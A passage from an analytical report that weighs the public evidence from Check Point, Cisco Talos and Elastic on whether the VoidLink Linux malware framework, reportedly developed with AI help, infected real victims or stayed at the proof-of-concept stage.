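A proof of concept normally shows that an idea can work, so Talos's use of the phrase is harder to reconcile with its own finding that VoidLink already had several victims. Talos based its judgment of VoidLink's maturity on Check Point's account of how the malware was developed, and didn't cite the victims, so that judgment is not independent of Check Point's.

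### Why files and servers don't prove an infection

The first known VoidLink file came from VirusTotal, but Sven Rath explained on Cybersecurity Today that the developer may have uploaded it as a test. The C2 server is also weak evidence of victims, because a developer needs one for testing too. The server also gave new implants to visitors who were not victims, including Rath.

Check Point also got into the control panel, which has a page for managing implants, but reported no evidence of infections. This suggests that the server wasn't controlling any obvious victims when the researchers looked, although Check Point didn't describe what the page listed. Other servers running the same software may have had victims that this panel wouldn't show.

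The VoidLink entry in Wiz's *Cloud Threat Landscape*, a cloud-security company's database of attacks, is not evidence that the malware had victims. It classes VoidLink as a "campaign" and gives its impact as "data exfiltration" (data theft). However, its only reference is Check Point's January report, which describes malware that can steal data but reports no case in which it did.

### UAT-9921

Cisco Talos first saw VoidLink used by a group it calls UAT-9921. It knows of several victims connected with the malware, with activity from September 2025 to January 2026. Most of the victims were in technology and some in financial services. Talos has medium confidence that the group has been active since at least 2019, though not necessarily with VoidLink.

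The phrase "VoidLink-related victims" may cover more than one kind of machine. UAT-9921 installs VoidLink's C2 server on machines it has already compromised, then uses them to scan other machines inside and outside the victim's network. The group also installs the implant, which hides the group and the server. Talos doesn't say how many machines had the implant, the server or both.

If the group runs its own servers, Check Point could have watched the developer's server for weeks without seeing any of these victims. The two companies also learn about attacks from different customers and data. Check Point's failure to find infections is therefore weak evidence against Talos's account.

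Talos does not name the victims, and security companies rarely do, but it also doesn't say how many there were and did not publish a file from any of them. To check that the malware was VoidLink, another company would need such a file, or at least a description of what Talos found on the September machines.

It is also unclear how UAT-9921 relates to VoidLink's developer. The group has tools that Talos took as a sign of inside knowledge, and it has source code for the kernel modules. However, anyone who found the developer's open server could for a time have downloaded source code, and Elastic later found a collection of VoidLink's rootkit files. If UAT-9921 was using VoidLink in September, it can't have first got it through a download from the server that winter. In that case, the group more likely wrote VoidLink, employed its developer or received it from somebody who did.

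Talos also wrote that development seemed to be split into teams. The leaked plans also describe three teams, but Check Point had already concluded that these were fictional. Talos may have had other evidence of teams, but it didn't describe any. It observed that UAT-9921 didn't seem to use AI tools in its attacks, so the evidence of AI use concerns how the malware was written.

### Attacks or security tests

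Talos could not rule out that UAT-9921's activity was part of red-team exercises. If it was, VoidLink would have been used on real networks, but those networks would have belonged to clients who had agreed to a test.

A testing company could have clients in both technology and finance and could have been working since 2019, so neither the range of victims nor the group's age counts against this explanation. The group's scanning is harder to explain, because Talos saw it scan whole blocks of network addresses, including some outside the compromised networks. A client can give permission to test only its own systems, and a large block may include other people's machines. Careless testers might scan them anyway, but the scanning makes ordinary criminal or espionage activity somewhat more likely.

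Talos still calls UAT-9921 a threat actor and its targets victims. The caveat is a reason to be cautious about counting these cases as attacks, but Talos gives no specific evidence that any of the organizations had ordered a test.

### Victims before the first plan

According to Check Point, development likely began in late November 2025, and the earliest project document it described is dated 27 November. The first victims Talos reported therefore appeared roughly two months or more before the project seems to have begun.

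Talos argued that the two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the documents recorded work on version 2.0 while the earlier activity involved version 1.0. The Hacker News (2026) concluded from this that work on VoidLink may have started much earlier than Check Point thought.

When the news site asked Check Point for a response, Pedro Drimel said his company had not seen evidence that VoidLink was used in September or that the group had been active since 2019. He did not accept or dispute Talos's dates, saying Check Point could not "independently verify activity outside of the datasets and sources available to us".

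An earlier version is a plausible explanation, but Talos didn't describe version 1.0 or explain how it differed from the later one. The text of Check Point's second report doesn't mention a version 2.0, so Talos may have taken that number from the documents that Check Point reproduced as images.

The version numbers in the malware don't show whether VoidLink was finished. The first file Rath found was labeled version 3.0 of the "implant core", which matches neither of Talos's numbers. If the numbers ran in order, the developer went from planning version 2.0 to releasing version 3.0 within about a week. That is possible with an AI tool, but the numbers would then be a poor guide to how long the project had existed.

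The version numbers may also refer to different things. Of the 35 plugins in Check Point Research's list, 33 have "v3" in their names, and none has "v1" or "v2". Sysdig found the same label on the plugin interface, so "v3" may mean only that a plugin works with that interface.

Elastic's files contain a longer history, but without dates. Elastic Security Labs identified at least four generations of the rootkit, the earliest written for a much older version of the Linux kernel. A comment in the files records the decision to hide some network connections with eBPF, a change Elastic places in the third generation. Sysdig quoted the same comment on 16 January, so the rootkit had probably reached that stage by then. That was about seven weeks after the first plan, which may have been enough time for somebody working with an AI tool. The generations are therefore compatible with a start in November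 or earlier.

A file recovered from a victim attacked in September would be much better evidence, especially if the victim's backups or network records confirmed its date. Those records wouldn't depend on numbers or dates that the developer could choose.

### What an earlier version would mean for the one-week claim

Check Point wrote that AI-driven development had produced "a first functional implant in under a week". If UAT-9921 put a working VoidLink implant on victims' machines in September, the December implant was not the first. Check Point would also be wrong that one person probably took VoidLink "from concept to a working, evolving reality" in that time, because the concept would already have been tested on real networks.

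Even if an earlier version existed, the developer's speed in late November and December would still be remarkable. Check Point saw the daily builds itself, and TRAE's files are evidence of how somebody produced that version. But the week's work would have been a rewrite or a major expansion, which is easier than inventing a framework because the developer would have known which features operators wanted and which methods had failed.

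Check Point's findings are consistent with this. The small codebase that the developer apparently gave the AI could have been Talos's version 1.0, since even a small implant can control a victim's machine. It could also have been a rough draft that never infected anyone. Check Point did not publish the code or describe what it could do, so nobody outside the company can compare it with what Talos found.

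Check Point Research repeated the "under a week" figure in its March digest, nearly seven weeks after Talos reported the September victims. Until one of the companies publishes more, the figure is best understood as the time from the first known plan to a working build of the version Check Point found.

### Elastic's evidence of use

Elastic Security Labs also concluded that somebody had used VoidLink on "actual targets". Its main evidence was a script for sending commands to the rootkit. The script's usage examples contained two Alibaba Cloud addresses, and Elastic inferred that the operator was attacking targets accessible from Chinese cloud systems.

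Elastic's table of findings labels both addresses as the operator's. Sysdig had already found one of them in the first loader, as the address of the C2 server, and Ontinue had found the same address in the implant. The examples therefore show that the developer or operator had real servers, but not that either address belonged to a victim.

A usage example for a script like this normally contains the address of the machine that receives the command. If that machine was the developer's own server, the developer was probably testing the rootkit there. UAT-9921 installs C2 servers on compromised machines, so the server could also have been a victim's. But it also held VoidLink's source code and plans, which a developer would be unlikely to keep on a compromised machine. None of the other companies' analyses mentions the second address.

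Elastic also cited a startup script that loads the rootkit from a fixed folder and hides one network port by default. Elastic thought this suggested active deployment. The folder has the same name as one in the leaked collection, so the script would suit a developer's test machine at least as well as a victim's.

Elastic also noticed that the oldest rootkit works around a quirk of one Linux version, and inferred that the developer had encountered it during real-world deployment. The developer could also have encountered it while testing on a machine with that version. Elastic's files are good evidence that the developer tested the rootkit on real systems, but they add little to Talos's evidence of victims.

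### The Windows version and later activity

Talos suspected that VoidLink also had a Windows implant, but it had no sample and didn't say what its indications were. It added only that the implant could load plugins by DLL side-loading, a common technique in which a legitimate Windows program loads a malicious file in place of a library it needs. A finished Windows implant would suggest that VoidLink was more mature than the Linux files show, but nobody has publicly followed up on Talos's suspicion.

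A limited search of news and the web up to early December 2026 found no reports of further victims and no newer version of VoidLink. The *UAT-9921* entry in Malpedia, a malware reference library hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists two references, both from February. It also states that the group has been active since 2019, but omits Talos's qualifier of "medium confidence".

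This silence has several possible explanations. The developer may have given up after Check Point exposed the project, or UAT-9921 may have stopped using malware that security products could now recognize. Either could also have continued with a version that nobody has connected to VoidLink. AI tools make it easy to rewrite and rename a program, and VoidLink's rootkits are designed to hide it from victims.
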